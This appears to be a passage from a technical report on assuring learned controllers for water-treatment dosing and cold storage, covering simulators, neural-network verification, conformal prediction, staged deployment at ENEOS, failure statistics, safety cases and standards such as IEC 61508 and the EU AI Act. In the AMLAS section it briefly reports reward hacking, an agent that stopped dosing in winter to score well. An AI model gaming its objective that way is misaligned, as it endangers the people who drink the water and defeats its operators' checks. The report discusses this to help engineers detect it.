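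Researchers often test wastewater controllers on the Benchmark Simulation Models. One of these, BSM2, covers a whole plant, including the tanks where bacteria break down pollutants, the settling tanks and the treatment of sludge. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, point out that ASM1, a standard model of the bacteria, omits nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas about 265 times as potent as carbon dioxide. A controller tested on such a model could save energy by blowing less air into the tanks, and the test would not measure the extra nitrous oxide. Extended versions of BSM2 include the gas, but they simulate sewage treatment, so a drinking-water plant cannot use them to test coagulation.

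Plants without a suitable simulator can train one on their records, but a learned simulator may be wrong about the actions that look best. Simethy and colleagues compared their learned simulator with BSM2 on 27 plans for using less air. BSM2 classed 17 as unsafe because of nitrous oxide, but the learned simulator classed 15 of those as safe. The safe plans saved a median of 2.4% of the aeration energy and the unsafe ones 7.0%, so a search for the plan that used the least energy would have favoured the unsafe ones.

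Their remedy is to simulate each plan a second time in segments, cutting it where the air supply or the inflow changes most. If the two predictions fall on different sides of the limit, the software rejects the plan. In one case the full simulation peaked at 0.043, under the threshold of 0.0465, but the segmented one peaked at 0.055 and the true peak was 0.060. Over 16 time steps, this check caught 93 of 187 mistaken approvals and blocked only 16 of 653 correct ones. Over 24 steps it caught none of 194 mistaken approvals, so it is useful only for short plans.

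Accuracy over one step is also a poor predictor of accuracy over many. Monsia and colleagues trained five versions of their imitation of EPANET, with nearly identical errors one step ahead (0.935 to 0.950). Over 50 steps, or about four hours, the errors ranged from 43 to 271. The two best versions had been trained to predict several steps ahead. A learned simulator also gives no warning when it is wrong. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that a conventional solver may fail to find a solution for a physically impossible state, but a neural network still produces an answer.

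### A test bench made from Drayton Valley's records

No simulator exists for the membrane pilot at Drayton Valley, so Coblin and colleagues built a test bench from the pilot's records. They wanted to choose a learning agent's settings, such as its learning rate (how much each new reading changes the agent), before the agent started learning on the plant. The settings only had to rank in the same order on the test bench as they would on the real plant, so the bench did not have to forecast the plant exactly.

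The team built four models from one week of data, about 350,000 steps with 142 signals each. Two were neural networks trained to predict the next reading, one of them with a memory of earlier readings. The other two were nearest-neighbour models, which look up three similar moments in the records and continue with what followed one of them. One measured similarity directly from the readings, and the other used a learned measure that also reflects how quickly the plant moves from one state to another. Each nearest-neighbour model was a set of five, each leaving out a different block of the data. The team judged every setting by its worst rank among the five.

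Each model then ran for 30,000 steps from the same starting point, using its own predictions as input. The neural networks tended to collapse after about 50 to 100 steps. At one reading per second, 100 steps is less than two minutes, but a change in coagulant takes about half an hour to show. The nearest-neighbour models did not collapse, and they produced membrane pressures that resembled the real ones, because every step they predict comes from the records. They were less accurate for the temperature and turbidity of the incoming water, but they generally ranked the learning rates correctly, which the neural networks did not.

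More data did not clearly help. A nearest-neighbour model built from a full year of data reproduced water temperature better than the one-week model but turbidity worse, and the results for pressure were mixed.

The hardest test was whether the records could represent a later month. The team trained an agent on six months of data, built the test bench from another six, and compared its recommendations with replayed data from April, May and July 2023. The test bench's results reflected that conditions would change in some way and favoured moderate learning rates, but they did not match the results from the specific months. Starting the simulation from moments that resembled the month being tested made little difference, even though the team chose those moments using data from that month, which a plant would not have in advance.

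All of this tested only prediction. The agent took no actions, so the models never had to represent the effect of a dose, which a test bench for a dosing controller would need to do. A nearest-neighbour model can only return recorded outcomes, so it cannot produce a flood worse than any in the records or the result of an untried dose. The method could help a plant choose a learning rate, but it provides no evidence that a controller is safe.

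### Proving what a network will output

Tests cover only the cases that somebody runs. Engineers can use neural-network verification to try to prove a statement about every input in a range, for example that the coagulant dose never falls below 25 mg/l while the raw water's turbidity is 40 to 60 NTU.

A tiny network shows how this works. Suppose it calculates the dose from the raw turbidity $r$ as

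$$d=20+\max(0,\,r-30)-\max(0,\,r-50)$$

For $r$ between 40 and 60, the first $\max$ term lies between 10 and 30 and the second between 0 and 10. If the verifier treats the two terms as unrelated, its lower bound on the dose is 20 + 10 − 10 = 20 mg/l, which is too low to prove the statement. It therefore splits the range at 50 NTU. Between 40 and 50 NTU, the second term is zero, so the dose is at least 20 + 10 = 30 mg/l. Between 50 and 60 NTU, the first term is at least 20 and the second at most 10, so the dose is again at least 30 mg/l, which proves the statement for the whole range.

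Large networks may need an enormous number of such splits. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explain that the problem is NP-hard and that in the worst case the work grows exponentially. The benchmarks that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe give an idea of what the best tools attempt:

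| Benchmark | Purpose of the network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Keeping a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| Cersyve | Certifying controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Recognising images | 138 million | 150,000 |

The image network is far larger, but proofs about such networks usually cover small changes to one picture, while a water plant would need a proof for its whole operating range. The predictor that Janjua and colleagues trained at Drayton Valley has 722,945 weights and well over 100 inputs, so a controller of that kind would be much larger than the control problems in the table. A proof is feasible for a controller with five well-chosen inputs and a few thousand weights.

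The verifier can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Its organisers had to tighten their rules because rounding errors can change the result close to a limit. An AI coding tool wrote the second-place program, Vibecheck, over two months. An owner who relies on a proof should have a second, unrelated program check it.

### Proofs about the controller and the plant together

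It is possible to prove that the dose stays above 25 mg/l without considering the plant, but proving that 25 mg/l is enough requires including how the plant responds. Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states, calculates step by step every state that could follow, and checks whether any is unsafe.

Suppose a cold-store controller checks the room temperature every ten minutes and runs the compressor until the next check only if the room is at 5 °C or above. Between checks, the heat load warms the room by 0.1 to 0.3 °C, and the compressor, when it runs, cools it by 0.4 °C. A room just below 5 °C can warm to at most 5.3 °C before the next check. The compressor then runs, and the room cools by at least 0.1 °C between checks until it is below 5 °C again. So a room that starts below 5 °C never exceeds 5.3 °C, however long the controller runs.

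The proof applies only if the heat load adds at most 0.3 °C per step. If a warm delivery raises this to 0.6 °C, the room keeps warming by 0.2 °C per step even with the compressor on, and it reaches 8 °C in a little over two hours. The proof then no longer applies to the plant, even though the controller has not changed.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what such a proof must specify, including the starting states, the plant's equations, the size of the disturbances, the length of time covered and the states that count as unsafe. An owner should be able to find these in any certificate and compare them with the worst days on record.

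In practice, the plant model is often very simple. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark models the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes nonlinear plants as hard even for ordinary forward analysis, because approximating both the network and the plant introduces errors. Marzari and colleagues add that most methods assume known dynamics and that there are still no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps. The water-distribution problem in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) has two pumping stations, one water tower and three dimensions, and the task is to construct a controller, not to verify a learned one.

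The closest example for chemical dosing comes from medicine. *Vancomycert* (2026) presents a neural network that doses an antibiotic, with a computer-checked proof that the dosing never exceeds the toxic limit, however long the treatment lasts. The researchers verified one property of the network, then proved that this property implies safety at every later step. A similar proof might rule out chlorine overdoses, but a water plant would also need a proof that chlorine never falls below the lower limit.

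For refrigeration, the closest case is a simulated heating and cooling system for eight zones at a Moroccan research site. Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) certified in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* that a learned controller would keep every zone between 20 and 26 °C. They estimated how much a small change in the state could alter the next temperatures. If every possible state is close enough to a recorded one, and the recorded temperatures stay far enough inside the limits, then no state can lead to a temperature outside them. The required margin was 0.997 °C.

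The certificate is weaker than it sounds, for three reasons:

- **Estimated sensitivity:** The team took the largest sensitivity of the building that appeared in the simulated data, and the true maximum could be larger.
- **Coverage:** Every possible set of room temperatures has to lie within 0.0107 °C of a recorded one. With eight zones and a range of six degrees, that would take more than $10^{19}$ records, and a simulated year has 52,560 steps.
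- **The margin itself:** The theorem requires recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, but the check that the team describes only confirms that they stayed between 20 and 26 °C.

Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate is valid only for the conditions their estimates cover. They also had to retrain the controller with 99% of the weight on comfort before it passed. The energy savings they report, 2.4% and 27.6%, came from two earlier controllers that let at least one zone leave the comfort range 15.4% and 37.8% of the time, respectively.

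### Conformal prediction and its broken promise

Conformal prediction needs no equations for the plant. It turns a model's past errors into a margin that holds with a stated probability. Engineers take $n$ days that the model did not train on, sort the errors by size, and use the error at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the margin, where $\alpha$ is the share of mistakes they accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 days and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 90. If the 90th error is 0.08 NTU and the model predicts 0.20 NTU for tomorrow, the true value will be at most 0.28 NTU with a probability of at least 90%. The reasoning is that tomorrow's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.

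A stricter guarantee of 99.9% needs at least 999 days, or 2.7 years, because with fewer days $k$ is larger than $n$. Simethy and colleagues set the thresholds for their real-plant tests with 64 stretches of data, too few to support a guarantee above 98.5%.

The guarantee is also an average over all days. Suppose 5% of the days in the data are stormy, and the margin is large enough on 94% of clear days but only 14% of stormy ones. Overall, the margin is large enough on the guaranteed 90% of days. In a wet spring with storms on 30% of days, that falls to 70%, even though the model and the storms are the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes the general problem that coverage falls when new data come more often from a difficult group.

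If the plant's response changes, tomorrow's error is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among past errors, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. In tests with air-quality sensors, Choi (2026) found that prediction intervals carried over from spring to autumn, or from one year to the next, contained the true value much less often than the target rate (*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*). Coverage is closer to the target when conditions stay the same. In a simulated water network, *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) reports 90.1% coverage for a 90% target, but 93.4% for a 95% target. A real network would also have sensor drift and delays.

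Some methods correct for certain kinds of shift. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new conditions, which only works if the data contain such cases. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2% on six datasets. That gap may be acceptable for a forecast, but in disinfection, a 99.9% guarantee that turned out to be 96.7% would fail on about 12 days a year instead of one day in almost three years.

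*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes using the same ranking as an alarm for industrial processes. If only one of 99 past errors was larger than today's, the chance of an error this large on an ordinary day is about 2%. Several such days in a row suggest that conditions have changed and the old margin no longer applies.

### Silent running and advice

In silent running, or shadow mode, the software receives live readings while the old controller or the operators still run the plant. The hotel controller has reached this stage. Unlike a replay, silent running exposes the software to delays and gaps in the data as they occur, and to conditions its designers have not seen.

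Simethy and colleagues imitated silent running with records from two Danish wastewater plants. The software had to accept or reject each plan before it was given the outcome. At the Avedøre plant near Copenhagen, a check that only rejected unfamiliar conditions let through unsafe plans in 26.6% of cases. Adding the segment check reduced this to 4.7%. The team regards this as evidence for using the software to screen plans, but not for letting it control a plant.

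Silent running can't show the effects of the controller's own commands, and it keeps putting the controller in situations that those commands would not have created. For example, the controller might have cooled a cold store deeply overnight, but the old thermostat was still controlling the temperature, so the room is warmer in the morning. The controller's next proposal is then for a state that it would normally avoid.

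In the next stage, the controller proposes commands and an operator decides whether to carry out each one. Staff can now see what the commands do, but only when the operator accepts them. The rejected proposals matter more for safety, so staff should record each one with the reason for rejecting it. Asking operators to write down their own dose before they see the proposal would also show whether they are still checking or just agreeing.

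### The handover at ENEOS

ENEOS Materials moved a reinforcement learning controller from a simulator to advising operators, and then to direct control of a chemical plant in Japan. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) describes the project, based on a talk by a manager at the company. Yokogawa, ENEOS Materials' partner in the project, sponsored the coverage.

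The plant in Yokkaichi purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation tower were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task because conventional controllers had not solved it, and did not replace the ones that worked well elsewhere.

The team first built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers then examined the controller's actions and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

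The controller began operating the valves itself only after that. It ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. Fixed rules limited its commands, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off at any time. The company says the controller has now been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

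A water plant or cold store could copy the order of these steps but would have to choose the trial dates carefully. A 35-day trial in January and February would end before the spring thaw. At ENEOS, the controller operated across the full range of seasonal temperatures only during the following year, after it had taken over.

Operators can also restrict the controller more tightly at first than ENEOS did. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a home heating trial in which the learned controller started by imitating the old one, and a fixed rule forbade any setpoint below 17 °C. A water plant could let the controller move the dose by at most 2 mg/l from the operator's choice. In the earlier dosing example, where each mg/l changes the settled turbidity by 0.05 NTU, the controller could then add at most 0.1 NTU. Staff could widen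 the limit after an agreed number of hours. The small changes in dose would also provide evidence about untried doses, which the old records lack.

### How many hours without a failure

If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time is implausible, so with 95% confidence

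$$\lambda\le\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that a controller fails at most once in 10,000 hours, a plant needs 30,000 hours (3.4 years) of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the plant needs about 47,000 hours (5.4 years).

| Running time without a failure | Failure rate it can rule out |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1 in 8 hours |
| 840 hours (the first ENEOS run) | More than 1 in 280 hours |
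| 1 year | More than 1 in 2,900 hours |
| 3.4 years | More than 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 3,000 years | More than 1 in 1,000 years |

The formula is an approximation that doesn't work for very small samples. Simethy and colleagues found no unsafe choices in one set of three test cases, but calculated that the true rate of such choices could still be as high as 71%.

Three years of operation without a dangerous command would support the assumption that the controller issues at most one a year, but no trial could directly support the target of one harmful event in 1,000 years. The rest of the risk reduction has to come from shutdowns and alarms that work independently of the controller. Staff can test these separately and much more often.

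The hours also have to include difficult conditions. If the thaw makes dosing hard on 20 days a year, a plant collects 480 such hours annually and would need more than 62 years to reach 30,000. Ten similar plants could collect 30,000 hours of ordinary operation in about four months, but a trial from September to December would miss the thaw at all of them. Chervonyi and colleagues' cooling simulator could run 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years, in about 41 days, but the results would include only the kinds of failure that its equations can produce.

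After retraining a controller, a plant may have to start collecting evidence again, because the failure-free record belongs to the old version. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so each version had at most 24 hours of operation. An owner could argue that the trial tests the whole procedure, including the retraining and the checks that each new version must pass. That is reasonable if the procedure stays the same and the checks are strict enough to reject bad versions, which engineers can test by deliberately submitting some. Otherwise, a plant that wants to rely on three years of evidence has to run the same version for three years, while its membranes, compressors and sensors age.

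## Safety cases, standards and law

Replays, proofs, trials and shutdown tests each show part of what an owner needs to know about a learned controller, and somebody has to judge whether together they are enough. A safety case is one way to set out that judgement. Standards and laws add further conditions, though most were not written with dosing agents or learned refrigeration controls in mind.

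### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the outlet valve closes within 30 seconds when filtered water exceeds 0.3 NTU". The evidence might be a record of 20 tests in which the valve did so. The argument is the reason those tests support the claim, such as that staff used the installed valve, meter and wiring. If they tested a spare valve in a workshop, the argument could be weak even if the record was accurate.

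Safety cases spread after a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil-platform fire of 1988. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, recommends separating three kinds of argument. Risk arguments explain how the design controls each hazard. Confidence arguments give reasons to trust the evidence, such as the competence of the testers. Operational arguments cover what staff must keep doing, such as calibrating the turbidity meter every week. When engineers mix these arguments, readers have trouble finding the core argument about risk.

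### The AMLAS method

Hawkins and other researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS for components that use machine learning. It has six stages, shown here with coagulant dosing as the example:

1. Scoping: Engineers start from the plant's hazard analysis and decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet. If a separate valve keeps cloudy water from customers, the component may have less to prove.
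2. Safety requirements: They turn those requirements into something measurable. "Coagulate the water properly" might become "keep settled water below 1 NTU when raw water is between 1 and 100 NTU, even if one sensor fails".
3. Data management: They specify what data they need and check four properties. Records from another river may not be relevant, and records without a spring thaw are incomplete. Readings from a dirty meter are inaccurate. A year with 345 easy days and 20 difficult ones is unbalanced.
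4. Model learning: Developers build several candidate models, test them on data kept back from training, and record why they chose one.
5. Verification: People who are sufficiently independent of the developers try to make the model fail, using data that the developers have never seen. They may also attempt a mathematical proof.
6. Deployment: Engineers connect the model to the plant, test it in realistic scenarios, and monitor whether the assumptions behind the earlier stages still hold.

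Each stage produces part of the argument, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Hawkins and colleagues require the deployment stage for the first installation and every later update. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake for cars, reports 34 pieces of safety evidence. A small water utility would probably need its supplier to produce most of the evidence for a controller.

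AMLAS mainly covers models trained once on a fixed, labelled dataset. A reinforcement-learning agent generates much of its own data by acting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. The four data properties then apply to the simulator and to how thoroughly the agent explores it. Verifiers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through unwanted behaviour, as Liu's agent did when it stopped dosing in winter.

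Imrie and colleagues tried their method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and keep collisions with obstacles to at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, 1,000 runs | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verifiers' general test, 500 runs | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
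| Verifiers' test starting near the obstacle, 250 runs | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the first two tests and failed the third, so the team concluded that the developers should return to the planning stage. Those verifying a dosing agent could likewise start their tests in the middle of a storm instead of on a random day.

The example also shows how easily a team can accept evidence that does not match its claim. The second requirement set a maximum of 20 steps, but the team compared it with an average of 15.9, and many missions could have taken well over 20 steps. The measured success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 runs has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could be below 60%.

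### A safety case for a coagulant-dosing agent

Suppose a plant wants an agent to choose its coagulant dose. A top claim that the water will meet the legal turbidity limit would let the agent use up the margin that operators had kept below it. A better claim compares the agent with current practice, which Hawkins and colleagues list as one source of criteria for acceptable risk:

*With version 1 of the agent choosing the dose, filtered water at this plant is no cloudier in any month than under the operators, and it exceeds 0.3 NTU no more often.*

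The claim applies to one version, one plant and a stated range of raw water, here 1 to 100 NTU. Three sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses adequate doses within the stated range. | Replays of every recorded storm and thaw; jar tests of its proposed doses; a period of silent running and one of advice to operators, each including a thaw |
| A bad dose does little harm. | Deliberately bad commands sent to the local controller, which should reject them; tests of an outlet valve with its own turbidity meter; a calculation of how long the tanks can supply customers while the valve is shut |
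| The plant detects conditions outside the range, and staff take over in time. | Alarms tested on simulated faults and on storms kept out of the training data; calibration records; unannounced drills, some at night |

The second sub-claim is the easiest to support because engineers can test the valve and the local controller as often as they like. Evidence for the first depends on a few difficult weeks a year, but each thaw adds more.

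The third part of the case is the weakest because it concerns conditions that nobody has recorded, so the plant can only test its alarms on imitations of them. For example, a change in organic matter may mean the raw water needs much more coagulant, even though its turbidity and temperature look normal. The problem takes at least half an hour to show in the filtered water. An operator then has to find a suitable dose by hand, perhaps for the first time in a year. If the plant cannot strengthen this part of the case, it can narrow the top claim and let the agent work only in the months when the river is stable.

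All three sub-claims also rely on turbidity as a stand-in for germs. The operators' dosing has the same weakness, so the comparison with them is fair.

### Confirmation bias

A team that sets out to show that a system is safe tends to find evidence that it is. Leveson argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always construct an argument for safety, even for an unsafe system, and that certification should not be based on such arguments. Hobbs (2015) cites research in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* finding it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

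Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the official review described the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and criticised a "culture of paper safety". But Hawkins quotes the review's finding that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. The review is therefore strong evidence against bad safety cases, but less so against the method itself.

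Hawkins replies to the objection by requiring developers to challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it. They record every serious challenge and choose a response: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an operational argument, or monitor for the problem during operation. The paper's example is an insulin pump, for which the first list of hazards covered low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. During the challenge step, the developers found a fourth hazard, allergic reactions to the pump's materials, and added a new claim to address it. In the dosing case, developers might find at the same step that nobody had considered the effect of more acidic water on old pipes.

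*Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes a countercase, a full argument that a safety case's top claim is false. A water plant could give two experienced operators access to all the agent's logs and ask them to argue that it will let cloudy water through in the next thaw.

These measures should help, but people who search for flaws can be biased too, as *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) acknowledges. No one has shown that safety cases make systems safer than other methods would. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at York themselves, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor and the concern about confirmation bias credible. They add that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, and that some researchers prefer detailed rules for each industry. For a small cold store, a rule requiring a separate thermostat and alarm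 may well achieve more than a long written argument.

### Integrity levels and learned software

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly when something goes wrong. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in general. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Engineers first decide how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, then give it one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

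| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures, if in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

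The middle column is for functions that the plant needs no more than once a year. The automatic shutdown in the earlier calculation of protective layers, which failed 1 time in 100, is at the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. But if a learned controller issued 20 dangerous commands a year, the shutdown would count as in frequent use, and its designers would have to meet the hourly figures instead.

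A learned controller cannot qualify for even SIL 1 on operating experience alone. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and showing this would take about 34 years without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for plant trials.

Engineers do not rely on such counts for conventional software, because it fails through mistakes in the specification, design or code rather than through wear. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for avoiding and finding mistakes, with stricter methods at higher levels. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test that code.

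A neural network doesn't fit this process well. Its developers often cannot write a complete specification, which is one reason they use learning, and no particular weight implements the requirement to raise the dose in a storm. IEC 61508 has little guidance on AI, but it advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at SIL 2 and above.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that continuously improving a model through further learning undermines earlier verification, because the software's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. It also warns that a model that keeps learning from common cases may neglect rare but critical ones, such as the spring thaw.

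The usual solution is to keep learned software out of the safety function. Under IEC 61511, a dosing agent can be part of the ordinary control system, which needs no SIL, while a separate safety system closes the outlet valve. Engineers are then not allowed to assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however well it has performed. This limit is reasonable for conventional controls but probably too lenient for a learned controller going through its first thaw.

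### What the AI-specific standards offer

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. An AI dosing agent with a separate outlet valve is an example of the second.

TR 5469 sorts AI technology by how well existing safety standards can cover it and by how much it affects the final system, and gives a rough indication of the risk of each combination. It discusses protective designs such as a supervisor that keeps the AI's behaviour within safe limits, and a mechanism that detects trouble and switches to another system. These resemble the safety filter and the Simplex architecture. An annex examines how far the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements that a plant could claim to meet.

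Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), is to set out requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and worked examples in Part 3. Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024. Part 3 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so its text could still change. According to ISO/IEC, AI specialists and functional-safety specialists are writing the series together. According to *Artificial intelligence*, DIN's German project page for Part 1, engineers should use Part 1 alongside the existing functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508 or 61511.

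### Guidance from CISA and its partners

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is closer to the daily work of a plant. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote it with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies set out four principles:

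1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether AI is the right tool for the task, and whether an established technology would do.
3. Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities and tests away from the working plant first.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes.

CISA recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds, and deciding in advance when the plant goes back to a system without AI. These measures address drift, a model's loss of accuracy as conditions change. A failsafe should return the process to conventional automation or manual control without disrupting critical operations. Staff also need a procedure for bypassing or replacing the AI.

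The agencies also warn that operators can come to depend on AI and lose their manual skills. They suggest training staff to check the AI against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. In a cold store, staff could check the food's temperature with a handheld thermometer.

CISA states that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in operational technology. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It is not clear how far this advice applies to a dosing agent. One of the reasons given, that AI can make up plausible but false information, fits chatbots best. The other, that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, applies to any learned controller. CISA also does not distinguish safety decisions from ordinary ones. Closing the outlet valve is clearly a safety decision,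 but choosing a coagulant dose affects safety too.

CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them, but it does not rule out such control. A person can easily approve each change to a dose that changes once a day, but not compressor commands issued every minute. A cold store would therefore have to set thresholds and call in a person when the controller approaches them.

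The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems lasting access to it. Software that only advises can work this way, but a controller in the cloud has to send setpoints back, which creates the kind of connection the agencies want to avoid. The document is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly concern office and business computing.

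### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 places detailed, binding obligations on high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, they generally apply only after a significant design change.

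The Act does not make clear whether a dosing agent is a safety component. Its 2024 definition includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, and an agent that adds too little coagulant could do that. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A plant cannot treat river water without dosing it, so a supplier could argue that the agent is part of normal operation. A learned alarm that closes the outlet valve would fit the description much better, so it could be classed as high-risk even though it makes the plant safer. A cautious utility would ask its supplier to treat both as high-risk.

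An optimising controller may fall outside the Act if it uses only equations and rules that engineers wrote, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such software. Yet this kind of controller can run a plant as close to its limits as a learned one can.

The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For water supply, the supplier checks its own compliance without an outside assessor. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Daily retraining could therefore continue without a new assessment each day, though a narrower description of what retraining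 may change would exempt fewer changes.

The list includes heating but not cooling or food storage, so a learned controller that sets the temperature of a cold room is not high-risk under this entry. The Act has a separate route to high-risk status for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. That route might apply to learned software that keeps a refrigeration plant's pressure vessels from bursting, but not to software that only keeps food cold. Food-hygiene law protects the people who eat the food.

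### Water safety plans and HACCP

Both industries already manage hazards in ways that do not depend on the type of controller. The World Health Organization recommends water safety plans, which cover the supply from the source to the tap. Food businesses use hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). EU law requires nearly all food businesses after the farm to have procedures based on HACCP, and it requires water suppliers to take a risk-based approach much like a water safety plan.

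The two are closely related, since the developers of water safety plans borrowed from HACCP. In both, a team lists the hazards, identifies the steps that control them, and sets a critical limit for each important step. The team also decides in advance what staff will do if a measurement passes the limit. The entries below are typical examples:

| | Water safety plan | HACCP plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Bacteria survive treatment | Bacteria grow in chilled food |
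| Control | Chlorine dosing | Refrigerated storage |
| Critical limit | At least 0.5 mg/l of chlorine leaving the plant | Food no warmer than 8 °C |
| Monitoring | Online analyser and daily manual samples | Air probe and regular checks of the food |
| Corrective action | Raise the dose, close the outlet, warn customers if necessary | Move the food to another room, discard any that was too warm for too long |

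Water safety plans emphasize having several barriers in a row more, because a water supplier cannot hold back a suspect batch as easily as a cold store can.

A critical limit usefully constrains a learned controller because the people who set it had no interest in the controller's savings. But it does not protect the margin between normal operation and the limit. If new software runs a cold room closer to 8 °C, staff have less time to move the food after a breakdown, and the corrective action may no longer be possible even though the written limit and action have not changed.

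A changed algorithm can therefore invalidate a plan without changing a word of it. Neither system names a new control algorithm as a reason to revalidate the plan, meaning to gather fresh evidence that its controls work. The general rules come close:

- The international HACCP code calls for a review after any change that could affect food safety, and for revalidation where necessary.
- EU food-hygiene law requires a business to review its procedures after any modification to the product, the process or any step. Replacing the software that controls a cold room arguably modifies the process, but the law leaves the extent of the review to the business.
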